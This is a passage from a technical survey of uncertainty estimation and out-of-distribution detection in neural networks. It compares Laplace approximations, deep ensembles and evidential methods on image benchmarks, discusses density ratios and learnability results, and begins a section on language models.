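This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the input's distance from them. The outputs vary more when an input produces stronger signals. Kang and colleagues found that unusual photographs often produce weaker signals in the later layers, so this variation could even shrink for such photographs.

### A Laplace approximation of the last layer

For a Laplace approximation, one trains a network as usual and then measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values $\hat{w}$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, including a term for the prior, the approximate posterior is a normal distribution:

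$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w},\, H^{-1}).$$

The distribution over weights is wide in directions where the loss hardly changes, because the data barely constrain those combinations of weights. Estimating this distribution for every weight of a large network takes a lot of computation, so a common version covers only the last layer. All the sampled networks then compute the same internal features and differ only in how they weight them. If an infrared photograph produces the same features as a photograph of a typical cat, each sampled network will give the same output for both.

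Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move far from the data along almost any ray. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that, for a two-class network, a Gaussian posterior over just the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence far from the data below a limit that is less than 1.

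The cat-and-dog classifier with a logit gap of $0.5t$ at distance $t$ shows why. Suppose that the slope of the gap is now uncertain, with a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Far enough out, every sampled network with a positive slope gives "dog" a probability near 1, and every one with a negative slope gives it a probability near 0. The averaged confidence therefore approaches the probability that the slope is positive:

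$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.977.$$

The mean gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $t$, so their ratio stays constant. The limiting confidence can still be too high to serve as a warning. Anyone who rejects predictions with confidence below 0.95 would accept those for all sufficiently distant inputs on this ray.

A deep ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is not guaranteed to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Far along a ray in input space, each member gives one class a probability near 1. If that class is "dog" for four of five members and another class for the fifth, the averaged confidence approaches 0.8 and the mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, approaches 0.72 bits. The confidence approaches 1 and the mutual information approaches zero if the class is "dog" for all five.

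### Evidential networks

An evidential network, like the Prior Network of Malinin and Gales, outputs the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. The width of that distribution is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so there are no members or samples to compare. Evidential deep learning (EDL) treats $\alpha_k - 1$ as the amount of evidence for class $k$, so an input with no evidence for any class gets the flat Dirichlet distribution. A related method, the posterior network, estimates the density of training examples around an input's internal features and converts that density into evidence.

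Unlike Prior Networks, these methods need no OOD examples for training. The width depends on the labels, the form of the loss and any regularisation penalty the designers add. Jiménez and colleagues cite several analyses which found that the estimates depend so strongly on this penalty that they are meaningful only relative to one another.

### The claim and its first tests

Kendall and Gal claim in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", "whereas epistemic uncertainty does". Bickford Smith and colleagues quote this claim in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

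Researchers usually test whether the epistemic estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs by computing it for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and reporting its AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the estimate ranks the inputs, so a high AUROC does not mean that the estimate is large enough.

Ovadia and colleagues made an early comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift in 2019. According to *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026), every method did badly, and an ensemble of only five networks did best.

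Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested both halves of the claim on a larger scale. They reimplemented nineteen methods and compared eighteen of them on ImageNet, starting from the same kind of pretrained network and leaving out one method that had memory and stability problems there. Twelve of the methods give a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Across the test images, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the method. A rank correlation of 1 means that both parts put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

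Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less data about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Using a different decomposition, they found correlations of at most 0.45. They conclude that the rest of the correlation comes from the formulas, not the images.

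If the two estimates rise and fall together, aleatoric estimates are unlikely to stay level when epistemic estimates rise on unfamiliar inputs. Aldomà and colleagues list three studies, including this one, in which aleatoric estimates picked out OOD inputs better than epistemic ones did. That fits Kang and colleagues' finding that individual networks tend to become less confident on unusual photographs. When each network in an ensemble is less confident, the average entropy rises, and the formula counts that entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

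Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs for their OOD test, with blur, noise and other corruptions severe enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. Deep ensembles and dropout were among the better methods. But a method's best score often came from a summary of its predictions other than the disagreement among its members.

### The comparison of November 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods with one software package and measured how well each method's epistemic estimate separated the test images from two groups of unfamiliar images. The "near" group for ImageNet included 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with the training classes, and 5,879 that people had individually checked to make sure they contained no training class. The "far" group contained textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the AUROC for the methods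 described above, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
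| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

Every value is above 0.5, so these estimates tend to rise on unfamiliar images. But most of that effect is already present in a single network's ordinary uncertainty score. The deep ensemble added about four points on the far ImageNet images and less than one on the near ones. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on the far images and did slightly better than the ensemble on the near ones. It can change how images rank by uncertainty when there are a thousand classes, though not when there are only two. Dropout made practically no difference on ImageNet and lowered both scores on CIFAR-10.

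The comparison may understate how well ensembles can do on ImageNet. Hofman, Damke and colleagues started from published ImageNet weights and trained for another 20 epochs. If all the ensemble members started from those weights, they would be more alike than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, the ensemble's advantage on near images was about three points. On ImageNet, methods that keep a set of possible class probabilities instead of averaging the members' predictions did somewhat better than the ensemble, reaching 0.806 on near images and 0.828 on far ones.

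The evidential methods did worse than the single network in every column. A successor to the posterior network scored 0.256 and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so its estimate was usually lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Mucsányi and colleagues had found evidential methods to be the best at a different task, predicting which ordinary test images a network would classify wrongly. This suggests that evidential estimates carry information, but mostly about which images of the familiar kind are difficult.

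### More familiar data can remove the warning

When a model has a fixed number of weights, training examples can reduce its uncertainty even on inputs unlike them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They fitted a linear layer to the internal features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples of these three classes, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no posterior.

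This can happen quickly. If the household in the cat-and-dog example had four times as many garden photographs, the standard deviation of the slope would fall by about half, from 0.25 to 0.125. If the mean stayed at 0.5, the limit on the classifier's confidence far from the data would rise from 0.977 to $\Phi(4)$, or 0.99997, even though the added photographs look nothing like the inputs there.

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish although OOD inputs would still exist. This is true of their linear last layer as long as the training images vary in every direction of its feature space, but it isn't true of every model. With the jagged kernel, a Gaussian process's uncertainty at $x = 3$ stayed nearly the same however many observations lay below zero. The last layer behaves more like the straight line fitted to the spring, whose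 prediction at 10 kg became less uncertain with every measurement at 1 kg. The experiment also does not show that the uncertainty of deep ensembles shrinks in the same way, since their members can differ in all their layers.

### Larger networks can agree more

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) observed that the members of an ensemble disagreed less as the networks grew. They would be expected to disagree more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. The paper tested ensembles of ten networks, and separately dropout networks, while varying the number of units and the number of training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the mutual information, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew, although their accuracy did not. On CIFAR-10 it was unexpectedly low for large networks with few training images, where it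 should have been highest.

ResNet-18, a more capable image classifier, showed a similar pattern. The ensemble's uncertainty rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, and only then began to fall, as it should. With fewer training images than that, it was also no higher on images the ensemble got wrong than on those it got right.

Fellaji and Pennerath then used the mutual information to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, the unfamiliar images had lower uncertainty on average than the familiar ones. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, which is the most common case in practice. They leave explaining this pattern to future work.

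*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports the same collapse in larger image models, including vision transformers, and compares it to what happens when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. Averaging within each member reduces the disagreement between members. Suppose that small networks give probabilities for "dog" that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each member is an average of 25 such networks, the members' probabilities vary with a standard deviation of only 0.04, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. If a large network works partly like an average of many smaller ones, comparing several large networks would hide disagreement in the same way. The paper proposes extracting the smaller models from inside a large one and comparing those, which it describes as an initial step.

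### A ceiling set by the number of members

The mutual information of an ensemble also has an upper limit. Imagine picking one of $M$ members at random and drawing a class from its prediction. The mutual information is the average amount that the class reveals about which member one picked. Identifying one of $M$ equally likely members takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so

$$I(y; \theta) \leq \log_2 M.$$

For five members the limit is 2.3 bits. The ensemble reaches it only if no two members give any probability to the same class, so that the member can always be identified from the class. A prediction over the thousand classes of ImageNet could have an entropy of almost 10 bits, and with five members at most about a quarter of that could be attributed to missing knowledge. Fifty members would raise the limit to 5.6 bits. The limit has no effect in the garden, because with only two classes the total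 is at most 1 bit.

Aldomà and colleagues derive a related bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction. They argue that because the estimate cannot rise past this bound, different degrees of shift look alike. That would matter if many inputs came close to the bound. For a detector that only has to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, a bound far above most estimates does little harm, and too little disagreement among the predictions being averaged seems the more pressing problem.

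They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, and sorted the images by a bound on the entropy. The house numbers were concentrated at the uncertain end, but many CIFAR-10 images were there too. At that end, the house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. A user who rejected everything there would also reject many valid images.

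This may seem to contradict *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), which reports an AUROC of 0.872 for an ensemble's mutual information on the same two sets of images. The results may differ because the two groups made different comparisons. House numbers can have higher mutual information overall because more of them have high total uncertainty, even if their mutual information is no higher than that of CIFAR-10 images with similar total uncertainty. In that case, mutual information adds little information beyond total uncertainty.

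### Networks that are wrong together

Disagreement between ensemble members can also rise on unfamiliar inputs and still be far too small. The hand-made ReLU networks that approximated $x^2$ between −1 and 1, with 4, 20 and 200 units, form a simple ensemble. Their predictions differ by no more than about 0.06 within that range. At $x = 3$ they predict 4.00, 4.80 and 4.98, with a mean of 4.59 and a standard deviation of 0.43. This rise in disagreement is consistent with Kendall and Gal's claim, but the true value is 9, so the error is about ten times the standard deviation. All three networks continue in nearly the same direction because the slope of the data at the edge of the range determines that direction.

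Rocha and colleagues measured this in trained networks with a chirp, a wave that oscillates faster further out. The target was

$$f(x, y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2),$$

and the 1,200 training points lay in a quarter circle, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. At distances between 2.2 and 4, an ensemble of six networks had an average error above 4, although the true values never leave the range from −1 to 1. The members' disagreement was only about 0.23 times the error. If the true function had behaved like one more member of the ensemble, the ratio would have been close to 1.

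In a second case, the target was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. At unfamiliar distances, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42, and its disagreement was 0.09 times its error. Rocha and colleagues then gave the networks $r$ directly, so that rotating a point around the origin did not change their predictions. At unfamiliar angles, this ensemble stayed accurate, and its disagreement was somewhat larger than its error. At unfamiliar distances, its error was 4.88, larger than the ordinary ensemble's, and its disagreement was no more reliable.

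The chirp's sine repeats every $2\pi$, so for 56.3% of the distant test points, $x^2 + y^2$ is equivalent to a value inside the training range. A program that searched through formulas recovered the sine from the training data and predicted those points almost perfectly. The ensemble disagreed more on them than on the other distant points, so its disagreement ranked the points that could be predicted from the training data as more uncertain.

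This second result is weaker evidence against ensembles. The training data cover only 61% of one period, and nothing in the design of a ReLU network favors a function that repeats. The ensemble's error was about the same on both groups of points, 4.43 and 4.21, so there was no difference in reliability for its disagreement to reflect. The low ratio should still worry a user, because it held for both groups.

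Jiménez and colleagues add that an ensemble's disagreement also leaves out part of the variation. The members all train on the same examples, so comparing them shows how much the random steps in training matter, but not how much the networks would have differed if trained on other examples. An error shared by all the members can even be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every member is off by 0.5 in some region. A network that learns its noise variance from the squared errors will estimate it as $0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$, of which only 0.01 is noise.

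### Better posteriors and what they would leave unsolved

Researchers who defend these methods mostly blame the approximation rather than the idea of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier write that the benefits depend on a reasonably faithful posterior and that each task calls for its own measure. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they compared mutual information with two other epistemic measures on three sets of unfamiliar images. Mutual information did best for all three methods, with AUROCs of 0.829–0.837 for dropout, 0.845–0.865 for the Laplace approximation and 0.856–0.872 for deep ensembles. A measure that counts only disagreement about the most probable class scored between 0.70 and 0.83.

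These results support mutual information as the best of the three epistemic measures, but they don't show that it is better than a single network's confidence, which the comparison did not include. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift and on how the experimenter chose the unfamiliar images.

The appeal to better posteriors answers some of the objections. It is consistent with the weak results for dropout. A method that recovered the disagreement hidden inside large networks might also correct the effect Fellaji and Pennerath found. But even an exact posterior can give no warning, as happened with the straight line fitted to the spring. An exact posterior over ReLU networks would have a similar weakness if its prior strongly favoured functions that continue beyond the data in the direction they were heading at its edge.

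Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two separate estimates instead of getting both from one formula. The best detector in their OOD test measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Its score was almost unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. However, it was the only method they had trained specifically to recognise corruptions of the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

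## Why being uncertain and being out of distribution are different things

Which label an input should have and whether it comes from a different distribution are separate questions. The table shows how their answers can combine for the garden's cat-and-dog classifier.

| | Classifier is confident | Classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear photograph of a cat | A furry shape behind the hedge |
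| Unfamiliar input | An airplane with features that the classifier uses to recognise dogs | A fox that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog |

The household wants to flag the bottom row, but a detector that flags uncertain predictions flags the right-hand column, so it raises a false alarm about the shape behind the hedge and misses the airplane.

Much of the work on detection has nevertheless treated unfamiliar inputs as uncertain ones. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, proposed flagging an input if its prediction has high entropy or it has low density under the training data. They tried four scores on an artificial example with two crescent-shaped classes and three clusters of OOD points. One distance score caught only the farthest cluster, and low softmax confidence caught only points near the boundary between the classes.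 Together, the four scores caught 99.6% of the OOD points. A similar combination did worse on photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 32–51% of pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, depending on the network.

Li and colleagues argue that adding more scores cannot solve the problem, because a classifier's features and outputs capture what separates its training classes and may not capture what makes an OOD input different. If they don't, any score computed from them will make errors that a better formula cannot remove.

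### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

The first premise is that training rewards only features that help to separate the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it photographs of dogs, which it had never been trained to tell from cats. The network's internal features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely.

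They measured how unusual the dogs' features were with the Mahalanobis distance, a common detection score. If $h(x)$ is the vector of features, $\mu_c$ the mean for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training features around their class means, the score is

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, after rescaling each direction by how much the training features vary in it. Its AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

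To see whether another formula could do better, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD photographs. A real detector doesn't have access to the OOD photographs in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC for the largest network they tested was more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might use the same features better.

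The second premise is that even when the features differ, nobody can know which differences matter without OOD examples. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but choosing those directions required the OOD images. The directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife.

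Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same kind of gap in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. A linear classifier trained on both ordinary and OOD data separated them with an AUROC of 0.87–1.00. Detectors fitted only to ordinary data scored 0.001 lower at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, usually 0.02–0.10 lower on unfamiliar classes similar to the training ones, and 0.29 lower on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Balachandran also proved that if OOD features differ from ordinary ones only in their mean, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC depends on the length of the shift after rescaling, but not on its direction. A classifier trained on both kinds of data can also use the direction.

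*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tests whether a linear detector can learn a generally useful direction from available OOD data. The first test, which resembles common practice, uses half of an OOD dataset to fit the detector and the other half to test it. The second fits the detector on other OOD datasets and tests it on one it was not trained on. The table gives the average AUROCs for both tests and for a score that uses no OOD data.

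| Training distribution | Fitted on the same OOD dataset | Fitted on other OOD datasets | No OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, fitting to other OOD datasets gave worse results than using no OOD data. Tuning a single constant on a separate OOD dataset did not inflate the results in this way, so the problem is with more flexible fits.

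### Doubt about the label

The third premise is that a classifier's output measures uncertainty about the label, which has no fixed relation to the distribution the input came from. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup has several reasonable labels, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that such photographs had much higher uncertainty than other ImageNet images. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the uncertainty scores had an AUROC of about 0.6.

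*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with noisy labels can have trouble telling familiar images from OOD ones. It traces much of this trouble to familiar images that the classifier labels wrongly and with low confidence, because their scores overlap with those of OOD images. Methods that make training more robust to wrong labels can raise accuracy without removing this overlap.

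A network can also be wrongly confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and gave it photographs of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate these dogs from the trucks.

They also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet or adapted to it. For each, they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. On average over three OOD datasets, detectors based on softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the OOD images, and detectors based on three other scores computed from the outputs accepted more than 60%. Detectors using the largest network did better but still accepted 45–56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score.

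### Why a rare input need not be foreign

A density model seems to avoid these difficulties, because it estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution without using labels. But the probability that an input is foreign also depends on where foreign inputs tend to fall. Let $p(x)$ be the density of ordinary inputs, $q(x)$ the density of OOD inputs and $\pi$ the share of OOD inputs in the stream. By Bayes' rule,

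$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

This rises with the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, the same ratio that corrects a test score for covariate shift. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score can do better than this ratio at any false-alarm rate.

Li and colleagues give an example with one number as the input. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same distribution with mean 2. The density ratio is

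$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{2x - 2}.$$

The inputs 2 and −2 are equally rare under the training distribution. If half of all inputs are OOD, an input at 2 has an 88% chance of being OOD, while an input at −2 has only a 0.25% chance. A detector that flags low-density inputs gives both the same score, and its AUROC is 0.855. Flagging high values of $x$ instead gives an AUROC of 0.921, the highest possible.

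A worse model of the training data can therefore be better at detecting OOD inputs. If a model wrongly centres ordinary inputs at −3, its density falls as $x$ rises through the region where nearly all inputs occur, so flagging low density gives an AUROC of about 0.921. This improvement depends on the OOD inputs being to the right of the ordinary ones. If the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead, the same model would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

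Density also depends on how one describes the input. If animals' weights are spread evenly between 1 and 100 kg, every weight in that range has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, the density is 100 times higher at 100 kg than at 1 kg. The ratio between the in-distribution and OOD densities at a given weight does not change, because both densities change by the same factor. Flagging low density is the best method if OOD inputs are spread evenly on the chosen scale, but inputs spread evenly in kilograms are not spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

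Even an accurate density model can reflect differences that are irrelevant to whether an input is out of distribution. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many cats as dogs, the average dog breed is 100 times rarer than the average cat breed. A model that captures how common each breed is would then rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat, although both are in distribution.

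Real density models show similar problems. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes on photographs of faces, and the models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at recognizing CIFAR-10 images as out of distribution. A Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, failed badly at recognizing textures as out of distribution. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had not trained on them.

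Aldomà and colleagues still recommend modelling $p(x)$ as a measure of "domain uncertainty", alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This would separate uncertainty about the input from uncertainty about the label, which helps in the case of the shape behind the hedge. But it would not provide $q(x)$, so it could not distinguish a rare in-distribution input from an out-of-distribution input with the same density $p(x)$.

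The density ratio also shows why a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not be a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. The ratio does not depend on the labels, the network or the loss. Paplhám and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as regret, which is how much a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. In their one-dimensional example, regret is high where the true curve oscillates too fast for the model to follow, even though data are plentiful there. The density ratio is high in a different region, where data are scarce.

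They then ranked 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, whose human labels, about fifty for each CIFAR-10 test image, let them estimate regret. Ranking the methods by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with ranking them by how well they detected unfamiliar images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and 0.04 when the unfamiliar images were very different. The correlation was higher with other losses, and reached 0.64 on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age. Success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a method measures missing knowledge about the label.

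### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure adds OOD examples to the training set and penalises confidence on them. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with small photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most of the unfamiliar datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers.

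The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10%, compared with ordinary training, on blurred, noisy or newly collected images of the original ten classes. These images still belonged to the training classes, but the penalty had made the network uncertain about a wide range of unusual images.

Adding a class for "anything else" removes one of the objections, because the network then has a correct answer for foreign inputs, but it still requires training examples for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

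### Larger models and the right words

Pretraining on large, varied collections of images weakens the first premise, because the network then learns features that its final classes do not require. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining generally improves detection, but higher accuracy alone is a less dependable sign of better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models with different training methods and found that more accurate models were not generally better at detection.

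*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a particularly hard test from ImageNet's own labelling errors. It collected 655 validation images that had an ImageNet label but showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the best detector for a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters accepted 80.2% of these mislabelled images. The best detector for DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on far more images, still accepted 64.4%.

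These images are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for members of the training classes. In the same study, detectors did much better on images less similar to those classes. With EVA02-L, another large pretrained network, the best detector accepted 65.0% of the mislabelled images, but 16.9% of a carefully checked set of other unfamiliar objects and 1.2% of a set of plants.

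Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can compare an image with any written label. Their detector flagged an image if it matched a list of outside labels better than the ImageNet class names. The table gives the share of the 655 images that the best model, SigLIP2-g, wrongly accepted with different lists.

| Outside labels | Accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| From a general dictionary | 68.9% |
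| Close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The true labels of the 655 images | 6.0% |

The model's features contained enough information to recognise nearly all the images as out of distribution. The detector lacked a description of the alternatives, which corresponds to $q(x)$ in Bayes' rule. This supports Li and colleagues' second premise but counts against their first for models pretrained at this scale.

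### When detection is learnable

A faulty test can also produce poor results. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, for a detector meant to flag memos among scanned documents. But memos were one of the classes in the training set, and the detector's sample of ordinary documents included them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

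Detectors built to recognize out-of-distribution inputs can do little better than chance. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the best family of detectors had an average AUROC of 0.553, where 0.5 is chance, even with its best member chosen for each setting.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when OOD detection can succeed in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 results. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples from the training distribution alone, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions in a stated family.

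"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable in general if the in-distribution and OOD distributions may overlap. The best decision in the overlap depends on how common OOD inputs are there, and in-distribution examples contain no information about that. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. These cover images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. It concludes that no single detection algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

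A learner may be unable to detect OOD inputs even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. Suppose the cat flap has recorded weights of 3.1, 4.0 and 4.6 kg. The in-distribution weights might cover the whole range between these values, or only the three values themselves, with OOD inputs filling the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible in such cases, however the learner chooses its rule.

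They also proved that OOD detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size $\tau$ always separates the in-distribution and OOD supports. The learner can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the in-distribution support. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the supports do not overlap and one of the two densities is smooth enough.

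These theorems are compatible with the failures above. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no gap between dogs and cats in its features, even though the two may be well separated as photographs. Measuring distance between photographs would avoid that problem, but the number of examples needed to fill the support grows very quickly with the number of pixels. A useful detector needs features that place ordinary inputs close together and foreign inputs away from them, and training a classifier does not guarantee such features.

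### Flagging a shift or handling it

Whether a system should flag an unfamiliar input depends on whether one of its labels is still correct. An infrared photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and the household would probably prefer the right label to a warning. Li and colleagues make the same point about noisy images and scans from a new hospital. Designers build networks and vary their training images so that predictions stay the same under such changes. The better this works, the harder it is to detect the changes from the predictions.

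In one of the paper's own examples, the language model BART was trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It then classified at least 95% of sentence pairs from a new dataset, drawn from image captions, as familiar. Li and colleagues count these as detection errors. But the new pairs have the same three possible labels, so confidence is appropriate wherever the model labels them correctly.

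A fox requires the opposite treatment, because "cat" and "dog" are both wrong however well the classifier generalises. Training the classifier to be unsure about everything unusual might stop it from mislabelling the fox, but could also stop it from recognising the infrared cat. If the household only wants to know whether someone has swapped the camera, it can check whether the photographs are still in colour, without using the classifier's confidence.

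## Language models: what counts as outside the training distribution

The household knows what its garden camera can photograph, so it can usually tell whether a picture comes from somewhere else. It is much harder to tell whether a text differs from those used to train a large language model. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it and writes by adding one token at a time. Its developers train it on a large share of everything people have written, and the leading companies do not disclose exactly which texts.

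A text can be absent from the training set and still be in distribution. Most long sentences are new, but those in ordinary English are typical draws from the training distribution. The distribution's support, meaning the set of texts that could occur, doesn't help much either, since nobody can list the texts that people could never have written. It is more useful to ask what is new about an input and how to show that the training data lacked that feature.

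| What is new | Example | How to show that it was absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A school arithmetic problem with different names and numbers | Write the question and keep it private |
| Combination of known steps | Two familiar operations in an order that never occurred | Control all the training data |
| Length | A proof longer than any in the training set | Control or measure the length of every training example |
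| Fact | The result of an election | Check that it happened after training ended |
| Method | A technique that nobody had published | Compare dates, and search for earlier versions under other names |

Test inputs with new wording are the easiest to create, but success on them is the weakest evidence of generalization. A text search of the training data can find a sentence but may miss a combination of steps, because the same steps could appear in other words or in another language. Researchers can limit the length of fine-tuning examples, but they seldom know how long the examples were in pretraining, the initial training on general text.

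Comparing dates with a language model's training cutoff usually shows whether a fact is new to the model, but less often whether a method is. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the list's editor knowing. A problem can therefore be listed as open even though its solution is in a model's training data.

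### Letter puzzles with known training data

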